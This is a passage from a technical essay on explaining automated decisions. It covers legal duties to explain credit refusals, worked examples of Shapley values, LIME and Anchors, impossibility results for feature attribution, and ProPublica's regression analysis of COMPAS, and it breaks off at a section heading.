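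The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the law required, and it answered in February with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). CK can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because few people could understand either. The Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. Austria can't create a blanket exemption for trade secrets. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the Vienna court must decide the dispute.

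American law requires a shorter explanation. Regulation B, as quoted in the BankersOnline forum thread *reg b adverse action*, requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, including the principal ones. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the key factors that hurt the score, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The official sample form is a checklist. The copy on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates in August 2026, includes boxes for bankruptcy, too many recent credit inquiries and insufficient collateral.

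A lender that uses a complicated classifier has to turn the score into a list like that. Feature attribution seems the natural tool, and Shapley values are the best-known method.

### Sharing out 0.6

Suppose a phone company computes a risk score from three yes-or-no features. L = 1 if the applicant has made late payments, H = 1 if the applicant has a short credit history, and M = 1 if the applicant has recently moved house. The company stores M, but the formula doesn't use it:

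score = 0.2 + 0.3L + 0.1H + 0.2LH

The company refuses anyone who scores 0.6 or more. An applicant with all three features scores 0.8 and is refused. An applicant with none of them scores 0.2, so the explanation must account for the 0.6 difference between these scores.

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the increase in earnings when they join. That increase depends on who has already joined, so the rule averages each player's credit over every possible order. For a classifier, the players are the features and the earnings are the score.

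| Order of arrival | Late payments | Short history | Recent move |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, H, M | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| L, M, H | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| M, L, H | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| H, L, M | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| H, M, L | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| M, H, L | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The joint term of 0.2 goes to whichever of L and H is added later, and averaging over the orders splits it equally between them. The three shares add up to 0.6, so the attribution satisfies completeness. Integrated gradients gives the same numbers here.

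The general formula for feature i, with n features in all, is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include i. The term v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those features arrive before i. With 20 features there are more than a million sets, so SHAP, the software that made Shapley values popular for classifiers, usually estimates these values from a sample of sets. One version does this by fitting a regression.

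Correcting a mistake in either the late payments or the short history would overturn the refusal. The formula gives 0.5 to someone with late payments and a long history, and the company accepts that person. It gives 0.3 to someone with a short history and no late payments. But an applicant who sees the Shapley values of 0.4 for late payments and 0.2 for the short history could conclude that only correcting the late payments would be enough, because subtracting the history's 0.2 from 0.8 leaves 0.6, which is still a refusal. The Shapley values are correct, but each is an average over situations in which other features are missing too, whereas the applicant wants to know what happens when one feature changes and everything else stays the same.

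### Compared with whom?

So far, "absent" has meant zero. That is natural for late payments but not for age or income, and the classifier can't run with those left blank. Somebody has to choose replacement values, and the attributions depend on that choice.

One option is to compare the applicant with a specific other person. If that person has no late payments but also has a short history, as many new customers would, late payments account for the whole difference in score and the short history accounts for none of it.

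Another option is to fill in the missing features with values from a population and average the resulting scores. Suppose that half of all applicants have late payments, half have a short history, these two features are unrelated, and the applicants with a short history are exactly those who recently moved. The company can draw the missing values either from all applicants or only from those who match this applicant on the features already present.

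| How absent features are filled in | Late payments | Short history | Recent move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.60 |
| From a person with only a short history | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| From all applicants | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.35 |
| From matching applicants | 0.233 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.35 |

In the last row, the recent move gets as large a share as the short history, although it isn't in the formula. This is because the company can infer a short history from a recent move, so learning of the move raises the expected score. The row above avoids this by applying the formula to impossible combinations of inputs, such as a short history without a recent move. A formula this simple can handle such combinations, but a learned classifier may give odd results for inputs unlike anything in its training data.

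For a letter to a refused applicant, filling in from all applicants seems safer, because it would be false to name the house move as a reason. Choosing the comparison person is harder. An applicant might reasonably want to be compared with the average customer, someone the company only just accepted, or someone with a perfect record. Each comparison gives a valid set of Shapley values, so the numbers mean little unless the company says which one it used.

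### Would a higher income help?

The phone company's features are either on or off, but a feature like income can go up or down, and people usually want to know which change would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of attribution methods can't reliably show this.

The family consists of methods that meet two conditions, completeness and linearity. For completeness, the reference point is the average score if the baseline is a whole population. Linearity applies to classifiers whose score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. It requires each feature's attribution to be the same as if that feature's function were the whole classifier. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

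The table gives approval scores for four hypothetical lenders. Each lender's score depends only on income, with straight lines between the points in the table. The applicant earns €30,000 and the baseline is someone who earns €10,000. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the baseline's.

| Lender | €10,000 (baseline) | €25,000 | €30,000 (applicant) | €35,000 | Attribution to income |
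|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

Income gets the same attribution at lenders A and B, but a raise would help the applicant at A and hurt them at B. Lenders A, C and D all score applicants earning between €25,000 and €35,000 the same way, yet income gets a positive attribution at A, a negative one at C and none at D. This is because the attribution depends on the score at €10,000, which can be raised or lowered without changing the scores near €30,000.

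With one feature, a function can rise or fall in any way near the applicant and still be bent away from the applicant, where the baseline lies, until the attribution equals any chosen number. This is nearly the whole proof. For several features, Bilodeau and colleagues use classifiers that respond only to the feature in question, and linearity reduces the problem to the one-feature case.

Any rule for reading the attribution must therefore give the same answer for a rising classifier and a falling one. If a rule recognises every rising classifier with probability at least p and every falling one with probability at least q, then p + q can't exceed 1. Flipping a coin achieves ½ + ½, and always answering "rising" achieves 1 + 0, so in the worst case using the attribution is no better than guessing. The same limit applies to telling whether the classifier responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau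 and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival in the analysis. Lender D shows why that conclusion doesn't follow from the values.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the applicant's value, or at least take more than a few values, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. Second, the set of possible classifiers must be rich enough to include functions that behave one way near the applicant and differently elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks with ReLU units meet this second condition. Linear models don't, and their attributions are informative. A lender could also exclude B by requiring that its score never fall as income rises, but that rule already guarantees that a raise can't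 hurt, so no attribution is needed to show it.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two answers to the objection that training might rarely produce anything like lender B. First, they prove that for a very simple family of functions, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn from a bell curve, the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time under mild conditions. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on average when the feature was above or below its original value. They then tried to predict this from the attributions. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method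 worked on images.

SHAP's result in the experiments may be partly due to how its attributions were read. The experiments used the rule that raising a feature would raise the output whenever its attribution was above some cut-off. This rule can fail if, for example, a lender's score rises linearly with income and an applicant earns less than average. SHAP gives income a negative attribution because it measures the shortfall from the average, even though a raise would increase the applicant's score. A user who checked which side of the average the applicant was on would avoid that mistake. No such correction can fix the method in general, since the theorem covers every way of reading the attribution, but the experiments may make SHAP look worse than it would be if used carefully.

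### Asking the classifier

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the classifier again with the feature changed. If an applicant earns €30,000, entering €35,000 instead shows whether that raise would improve the score. The phone company could answer its applicant's question with two runs, one without the late payments and one with a longer history.

They also work out how many runs are enough to detect whether a classifier responds to a feature. Suppose the score can't change faster than L per unit of the feature (this L is a speed limit and has nothing to do with late payments). To detect a response of size ε within a distance δ, pick n values at random in that range and report a response if any of them produces one. This never raises a false alarm, and it catches a real response with probability of at least

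1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With a speed limit of 1, a response of 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, five runs catch it 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, so catching ten pixels of a watermark a little over 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs. A computer can easily do that many, and an exhaustive search would need far more, but the method wouldn't scale to every patch of a photograph.

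The greater drawback is that somebody has to decide what to ask. An attribution is a ready-made list, which is probably much of its appeal to a company that has to fill in a form.

### Retrain the model and the reason changes

Even if a lender reads its attributions correctly, it may get different ones next month. Lenders retrain their classifiers, and when two features carry much the same information, such as annual income and the ratio of debt to income, one trained classifier can rely more on income and the next on the ratio, with equal accuracy. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (May 2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can avoid this problem.

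A ranking of features can have three desirable properties. It is faithful to a classifier if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the larger attribution. It is stable if it is the same for every classifier that training might produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties. (Completeness here does not mean that attributions add up.) Suppose income has a larger attribution than the debt ratio in one classifier, and a smaller one in another that is equally good. A complete ranking must put one of these features above the other. If it puts income higher and is stable, it does so for both classifiers, so it is unfaithful to the one that relies more on the debt ratio. If it puts the debt ratio higher, it is unfaithful to the one that relies more on income.

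The argument is short and may seem to assume its conclusion, since it depends almost entirely on the premise that good classifiers rank features differently. Caraker and colleagues argue that correlated features make this almost unavoidable when training involves chance. If two features are interchangeable in the data and the algorithm doesn't favor either, each should rank higher half the time. On a standard breast cancer dataset, the ranking of such a pair flipped between retrained models 48% of the time. Across 77 public datasets, 68% had some instability of this kind.

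Their remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the attributions, and report a tie where the average doesn't separate two features. Rankings then flip less than 1% of the time. This seems right for a scientist who wants to know which measurements predict a disease, but less suitable for a refused borrower, because the lender used only one of the 25 models to refuse the loan, and that model may have relied heavily on the debt ratio. The EU judgment is about the procedure actually applied. A lender can satisfy faithfulness and completeness by explaining the model it used, but it will then sometimes give two identical applicants different reasons in different months.

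### Reasons that settle the decision

A different tradition drops the numbers. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, surveys methods that look for a set of features sufficient to fix the decision, whatever values the others take. In symbols, for an applicant with values v and a decision c, a set X is sufficient if

for every possible input x: if x_i = v_i for all i in X, then the classifier's decision on x is c

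The explanation is a sufficient set of inputs that would no longer be sufficient if any were dropped. For the phone company, late payments alone don't guarantee a refusal, since the score could be 0.5, and neither does a short credit history alone. Together they do, so the explanation is "late payments and a short credit history", which correctly omits the house move.

The same survey defines a contrastive explanation as a set of features that could reverse the decision if they alone were allowed to change, again with no unnecessary features. The phone applicant has two, "late payments" and "short history", each a single feature. Every sufficient set must include at least one feature from every contrastive set, because otherwise the features outside the sufficient set could change and reverse the decision. Someone with the full list of one type of explanation can work out the full list of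 the other.

To find a sufficient set, a program starts with all the features and considers each in turn. It uses an automated reasoner to check whether any input with the same values for the other remaining features gets a different decision. If none does, the program drops the feature. This requires a logical description of the classifier, and the checks are very hard in the worst case, although Marques-Silva notes that modern reasoners routinely handle formulas with millions of variables.

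The method is useful even for classifiers that people consider readable. One of the survey's examples is a decision tree that classifies tic-tac-toe positions. For one position, the tree checks five squares, and anyone reading the path would report all five, although an x in both right-hand corners is enough to determine the answer. Trees can contain any number of such redundant checks. So even with a readable model, which Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions, the reasons people read from it can be longer than they need.

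Marques-Silva calls popular methods such as LIME and SHAP "logically unsound" because their explanations can be consistent with opposite decisions. The survey mentions an explanation that fits both a declined loan application and an approved one. Caraker and colleagues mention a later result by Huang and Marques-Silva that SHAP can rank features in the wrong order when inputs are yes-or-no.

The two approaches can give different answers even in a small case. A lender approves everyone who has a guarantor, and approves others only if they have no late payments. An applicant with a guarantor and late payments gets the loan. On the logical approach, the late payments are irrelevant because the guarantor is enough for approval. Shapley values still give the late payments a share of the decision. If approval counts as 1 and the four possible kinds of applicant are equally common, the guarantor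 gets 0.375 and the late payments get −0.125.

### In defence of Shapley values

A defender of Shapley values can accept that arithmetic and still reject the complaint. Three-quarters of all applicants get a loan, but only half of those with late payments do. The −0.125 reflects the fact that late payments count against the applicant until the guarantor is taken into account, which the logical explanation omits. The two methods are suited to different questions, and it is a mistake to use one to answer a question meant for the other.

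A similar reply works for the two impossibility results. Caraker and colleagues say that theirs is not a criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes the Shapley values of each model it is given. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns the model's behaviour near the applicant, while Shapley values divide up the difference in the model's output between the applicant and a baseline that may be far away. At lender A, income does account for the 0.3 difference between this applicant and someone on €10,000.

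Defenders can also cite Shapley's proof that only one rule divides the whole total, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to players who never contribute, and adds up correctly when two games are combined. Lundberg and Lee relied on a similar uniqueness result when they proposed SHAP. Once the baseline is fixed, these are the only numbers with all four properties.

Logical explanations can be much longer than necessary because they must hold for every possible combination of the other features, including combinations no real applicant has. The survey describes work on restricting them to plausible inputs, and on finding shorter sets of features that determine the decision with high probability instead of certainty. Both approaches require choosing a population, which is also what makes Shapley values awkward.

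These replies justify using the Shapley value as a description, but not as advice. Even if we accept them, an applicant who sees 0.2 for a short history can't infer that fixing it wouldn't be enough. Few refused customers will know that, so a company that sends them such numbers without a warning encourages them to draw the wrong conclusion.

### What a lender can put in the letter

An attribution can meet the US requirement to give specific principal reasons reasonably well. For the phone applicant, every method that fills in blanks from a population ranks late payments first, and a letter listing late payments and a short history would be accurate. The rule doesn't require the lender to put a number on each reason. The lender should still compute the attributions for the model that made the decision and compare the applicant with somebody relevant, such as a person it would have accepted.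 As the table of baselines showed, comparing the applicant with someone who also has a short history would remove short history from the list of reasons. If two correlated features are nearly tied, listing both is more honest than listing whichever one ranks higher under a particular random seed.

*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and let them correct errors. Showing this data doesn't require attribution, and listing only the top few features would fall short, because an item with a small attribution could still be wrong.

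The EU court suggested stating how different data would have changed the result, and attributions are poorly suited to this. A contrastive explanation or a few more runs of the classifier would provide such a statement: "with no late payments you would have scored 0.3, with a longer credit history 0.5, and we accept anyone below 0.6." This is short, true and easy to understand, and it does not disclose the formula. The national court must judge whether it also adequately describes the procedure and principles applied, and CK would presumably still want to know which of her data were used.

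An attribution also doesn't show that a refusal was fair. In November 2026 the US Federal Reserve warned that the rent and employment records lenders use can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). An attribution of 0.3 to rent history shows that the score depends on rent history, but testing whether rent history is a proxy for ethnicity requires data on who in the population has which records. Caraker and colleagues add that when features are correlated, an audit that looks for proxies in SHAP rankings can reach a different conclusion each time the lender retrains the model.

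The score CK received indicated that she was a good risk, but the phone company had acted on one that indicated the opposite. Even perfect Shapley values for the score she was sent would have explained the wrong result. The Court held that the agency must explain how it reached the actual result, including why that result differed from the one it gave her. A regulator or judge who obtains the formula can check the explanation by entering her data, seeing whether it produces a refusal, and then changing one item at a time.

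## Wolves, huskies and snow: approximating one decision

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background near the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. The researchers wanted to see whether people could work this out from explanations of single decisions.

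The explanations came from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which the same paper introduced. Rerunning a classifier with one part of the input changed shows the effect of that part. LIME instead reruns the classifier many times, changing many parts at once, and summarizes the results in a formula short enough to read. The formula is a local surrogate, meant to imitate the classifier only near one input.

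### How LIME builds the formula

LIME first divides the photograph into patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It then makes altered copies by switching patches off at random, which in the 2016 paper meant painting them grey. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the "wolf" score. It needs only these scores, so it works with any classifier. It then fits a linear formula in which each visible patch adds a fixed amount to the score, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original.

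In symbols, let f be the classifier's score, x the photograph and z an altered copy. Let z′ be the list of 1s and 0s that records which patches of z are visible, and g the simple formula. LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ_z π_x(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The loss L is the sum of the formula's squared errors, weighted by the closeness kernel π so that errors on copies nearer the original count for more. D is the distance between a copy and the original, and the kernel width σ determines how quickly the weight falls with that distance. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to zero for formulas that use at most K patches and to infinity for longer ones. Finding the best such formula exactly would take too long, so they choose K patches with Lasso, a standard method for selecting a few useful features,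 and then fit the formula's weights.

For text, LIME deletes words instead of patches. *LIME*, a 2016 blog post introducing the method, describes a classifier that gave a message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. The fitted formula assigned 0.14 to the word "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", both from the email header. Deleting both should therefore lower the probability to 0.31, and the classifier's actual output was close to that.

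In the toy spam filter, the message with "money" and an unknown sender scores 0.9. It has only three altered copies, two with one feature removed and one with both removed. The best-fitting line depends on the closeness weights given to these copies.

| Weight of copies with one feature removed | Weight of copy with both removed | "Money" | Unknown sender | Line's score for the message (true: 0.9) | Line's score with both removed (true: 0.1) |
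|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.78 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.87 | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | almost 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.40 |

The attributions in the first row match those from integrated gradients, and those in the last row match the ones from removing one feature at a time. Each line is the best fit for its weights. No line matches all four scores, because a line can't represent the filter's joint term.

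### What the students saw

The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were right. The classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky, and a husky on snow for a wolf. Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The researchers then showed them the same photographs with LIME's explanations and asked again.

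| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but some students might have spotted the snow just by looking at the ten photographs a second time, and the study had no comparison group that did so without explanations. It also didn't test a classifier that worked properly, so it can't show how often the explanations would lead people to wrongly suspect the background.

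More importantly, the experimenters had planted the flaw, so they knew what a good answer looked like. They had also chosen a flaw that LIME can display, since snow occupies patches of the image. The result shows that explanations can help trained people recognise a strong, visible shortcut, but it is much weaker evidence that explanations help people find flaws nobody has thought of.

A second experiment used a flaw that the researchers hadn't planted. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" was 94% accurate on held-out messages, partly because it relied on headers. The header word "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about religion, the classifier was 57% accurate. A version trained without many of the misleading words was less accurate on the messages (89%) but more accurate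 on the web pages (69%). The participants were recruited online and weren't machine learning experts. After comparing explanations, most of them picked the version that did better on the web pages, although the other had scored higher on the held-out messages. But they only had to choose between two classifiers, which is easier than judging one alone.

Some evidence also suggests that LIME finds the features a classifier uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained interpretable classifiers on product reviews, so they knew which words each one used. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average.

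### Half the picture is missing

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports that LIME's current image software makes 1,000 copies of a photograph by default, and that each patch has a 50% chance of being hidden in each copy. With 100 patches, about 96% of the copies have between 40 and 60 patches hidden, and only about one in 25,000 has 30 or fewer hidden. LIME therefore takes almost no samples near the original photograph, although it is supposed to describe how the classifier behaves there.

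The closeness weights can't fix this, because nearly all the copies have between 40% and 60% of their patches hidden. With the default kernel, a copy with 40% hidden gets a weight of 0.67, and one with 60% hidden gets 0.34. The weighting therefore mostly affects the relative importance of pictures that are missing about half their content.

In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) show what this does to a photograph of a hyena that a network recognised with 99% confidence. With 50 patches, some stood out in the explanation. As the number rose to 200, the copies' scores became more alike, which left little variation for the line to fit, and the explanation blurred. Their remedy is to draw the proportion of visible patches first, anywhere from none to all, and then choose the patches. The explanation then highlighted the same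 part of the picture however finely they divided it. The 2016 paper described drawing the number of visible patches at random, so the problem lies partly in the software.

The software's default replacement colour, the average colour of each hidden patch, is also risky. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that a patch which already looks like its replacement can get a weight near zero even if the classifier depends on it. Smooth snow painted in its average colour is still white, so with this default LIME might have missed the snow that the students were supposed to find.

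Grey patches avoid that mistake but produce pictures unlike real photographs, and a classifier may behave differently on them. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes filling the gaps with plausible content from a second network. The copies then look more natural, but the explanation also depends on what that network generates.

### Too wide, too narrow, or in the wrong bin

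The kernel width is difficult to choose, and *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes what goes wrong at either extreme. If the kernel is too wide, a simple linear model has to approximate the whole classifier. If it is too narrow, only samples almost identical to the input count, and the best fit is a constant that attributes nothing to any feature.

Widths in between can fail too. Garreau and von Luxburg applied LIME to the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight additional features that have no effect on the function. At a width of 1, LIME gave the first two features weights of about 11.4 and −4.1 and the rest about zero. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation, although the function depends on it as strongly as on the first.

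The problem comes from how LIME handles tables of numbers. It can't come from curvature, because this function is a straight line. By default, LIME sorts each feature into four bins with equal shares of the training data, then fits the surrogate using only whether each sample's value falls in the same bin as the input's.

Suppose a lender's score depends only on income and rises steadily from 0 at no income to 1 at €100,000, with incomes spread evenly over that range. With four bins, an applicant on €45,000 is in the second, where the average score is 0.375. The average in the other bins is 0.542, so LIME gives income a weight of −0.17. An applicant on €55,000 is in the third bin and gets +0.17, even though the same raise would increase both applicants' scores equally. With five bins, both applicants fall in the middle one, where the average score equals the average elsewhere, so income gets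 a weight of zero.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) reports the same effect in a linear model with ten features, where using five bins instead of four brought every weight close to zero. The weights are correct as comparisons between one bin and the rest, but most readers would think they show what happens when income goes up.

When the classifier is curved near the input, even a well-chosen kernel may not produce a faithful line. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested measuring how well the line fits the samples and showing users the result. A good fit means only that the line matches the classifier on those samples.

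### Running it again

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. A wider kernel makes the explanations more consistent, but *OptiLIME* (2020) finds that it also makes LIME's linear model fit the classifier less closely.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that a simplified LIME for continuous features avoids some of this instability. This version uses no bins and draws samples from a bell curve centred on the input. With enough samples, its explanation approaches the classifier's average gradient in that neighbourhood. If the classifier's gradient never exceeds G and the bell curve has width σ, the explanations of two inputs differ by at most G/(2σ) times the distance between the inputs. The guarantee weakens as the neighbourhood shrinks,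 so the same trade-off remains. It also covers only stability, and a stable explanation can still be wrong.

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) compared LIME with KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by fitting a regression. Patel trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel then grouped ages into bins and, without retraining the forest, replaced each person's age with a representative age for their bin. The six conditions used three, five or ten bins, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people. With three bins of equal width, the forest received an age of 29.2 for everyone under about 41.

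Patel explained the same 120 decisions in every condition, and measured each method's noise level by rerunning it on the original ages with new random draws. KernelSHAP's attribution to age changed by more than its noise level in all six conditions, by median factors of 2.4 to 59. LIME's did so in two, both with three bins. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than KernelSHAP.

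LIME's higher noise may hide changes of a similar size, so we can't conclude that it copes better with binning. KernelSHAP's movement is not necessarily a fault either. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, binning age is exactly equivalent to explaining the original forest for a person of the representative age, compared with others whose ages have been replaced in the same way. If the forest treats a 20-year-old as a 29-year-old, a faithful attribution should change.

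Some of LIME's inconsistency may come from using fewer inputs. It used 5,000 per explanation, while KernelSHAP used about 60,000, testing 1,500 combinations of features against 40 people each. The experiment also covers only one feature of one dataset, and expressing each attribution as a share of the total reduces the count of conditions from two to one.

The three most important features typically stayed the same in every condition, which is the more practical finding for many users. People who use LIME to shortlist features have less to worry about than those who quote its numbers. However, LIME's lines didn't fit especially well in any condition. On the original data, the typical line accounted for about 55% of the weighted variation in the forest's scores, and a fifth of the lines accounted for less than half.

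### Anchors: a rule with a stated reach

Even when the line fits the samples well, a reader can't tell which other inputs it applies to. If LIME gives "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", a reader may expect "not" to be positive in "This movie is not good" too. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposes replacing the line with a rule. For the first review, the rule is that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the classifier almost always labels the review "positive". The reader can tell that this rule doesn't cover a review missing either word.

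A rule A that fits the input x has two measures:

precision(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A

coverage(A) = the probability that z satisfies A

Here f gives the classifier's decision, and z is drawn from a chosen distribution of altered inputs. Anchors looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that, with high confidence, have a precision above a threshold (usually 95%). In the toy spam filter, if all four kinds of message are equally common, "contains 'money'" has a precision of 50% and a coverage of 50%. Adding "and the sender is unknown" raises precision to 100% and lowers coverage to 25%. An anchor is a looser version of a logically sufficient set of features because it allows some exceptions.

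The search begins with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the best few rules at each stage. It can't calculate precision exactly for most classifiers, so it estimates precision by querying the classifier, with extra queries for candidate rules that are hard to tell apart. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the default software for text looks for the shortest rule instead of measuring coverage, because short rules tend to apply to more inputs.

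Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors and LIME explanations on 26 students with some training in machine learning. The students had to predict a classifier's answers on new cases and could say "I don't know". After seeing one anchor for a census income classifier, they answered 43% of the cases, all correctly. After seeing one LIME explanation, they answered 89% and got 68% of those right, or roughly 61 right answers and 28 wrong ones per 100 cases. Which explanation is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

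The advantage varied. After two explanations on the same census task, precision was 87% with anchors and 90% with LIME. On a task about predicting reoffending, the two methods were level after one explanation, but after two, precision was 96% with anchors and 73% with LIME. Students also answered faster with anchors in every comparison.

Anchors are least useful near a decision boundary. One man in the census data had a predicted probability of 0.57 of being a high earner. His anchor needed nine of his twelve features, so it covers almost nobody else. The anchor shows that the decision was close, but a LIME explanation may better show what pushed it either way.

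The stated precision also depends on how the method alters inputs. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues filled in the remaining features from real records, and average precision on new real cases was between 93% and 99.7% across nine combinations of dataset and classifier. For photographs, they kept the anchor's patches and covered the rest with another picture. A network still classified a dog's face on a human body as "beagle". A precision of 95% on such composites is weak evidence of how well the rule works on ordinary photographs. The rule also can't be applied to another picture, because its patches are specific to the original.

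### How far the snow explanation reaches

For one husky photograph, LIME's line indicates that the "wolf" score tends to be higher when the snow is visible, across copies with random patches greyed out. The better the line fits the scores for those copies, the more reliably it summarizes them. Someone who doubts the explanation can hide only the snow and compare the drop in the score with the drop the line predicts, or run LIME again with a new random choice of patches.

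Most of the students came to believe more broadly that the classifier relies on snow, which is a claim about other photographs. A local surrogate can suggest this, but a correct explanation of one picture doesn't show whether the classifier uses the animal's face in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues had better grounds for the claim, because they had chosen the training pictures and seen the classifier's predictions follow the snow in 60 others.

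## The COMPAS risk score: approximating a whole classifier

A surrogate can also approximate a classifier on every input, which is especially useful when the classifier is secret. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, scoring each person from 1 to 10. Its owner, then called Northpointe and later equivant, treated the formula as a trade secret.

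In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated whether the scores were biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, and matched them with court records. For 6,172 defendants, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome was whether COMPAS had rated the person a medium or high risk (5 or above) instead of a low one. The main terms were

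log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.526 + 0.477 × black + 1.308 × under 25 − 1.356 × over 45 + 0.269 × number of priors + …

where p is the probability of a medium or high rating, and "black", "under 25" and "over 45" are each 1 if true and 0 if not. The remaining terms cover sex, other ethnic groups, the type of charge and whether the police arrested the person again within two years.

ProPublica concluded that race was "quite predictive" of a higher score. It reported that, after adjusting for the other factors, black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high rating, and 77% more likely on COMPAS's separate violence score.

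The 45% applies to only one kind of defendant. According to the formula, a white man aged 25 to 45 with no priors, a felony charge and no later arrest has a 17.9% chance of a medium or high rating. For a black man who is otherwise identical, the chance is 25.9%, which is 45% higher. If both men have ten priors, the chances are 76% for the white man and 84% for the black man, which is only 10% higher, although the coefficient for race is 0.477 in both cases.

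A variable can have a large coefficient in the regression even if COMPAS doesn't use it. A new arrest within two years has a coefficient of 0.686, which is larger than the one for being black, but COMPAS can't have used those arrests because they hadn't happened yet. ProPublica included them to compare people who went on to behave similarly, and the coefficient is positive because whatever COMPAS does use helps to predict arrests. Race could also have a positive coefficient because it is correlated with what COMPAS uses.

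Northpointe rejected the accusation of bias by using a different definition of fairness, predictive parity, which requires a rating to mean the same chance of reoffending for each group. ProPublica's own figures show that COMPAS came close to this, as 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high ratings reoffended. But among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received those ratings. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) also defended the tool, concluding in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics. Both definitions of fairness compare COMPAS's errors across groups, and neither shows what the score is computed from.

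### What three age bands hid

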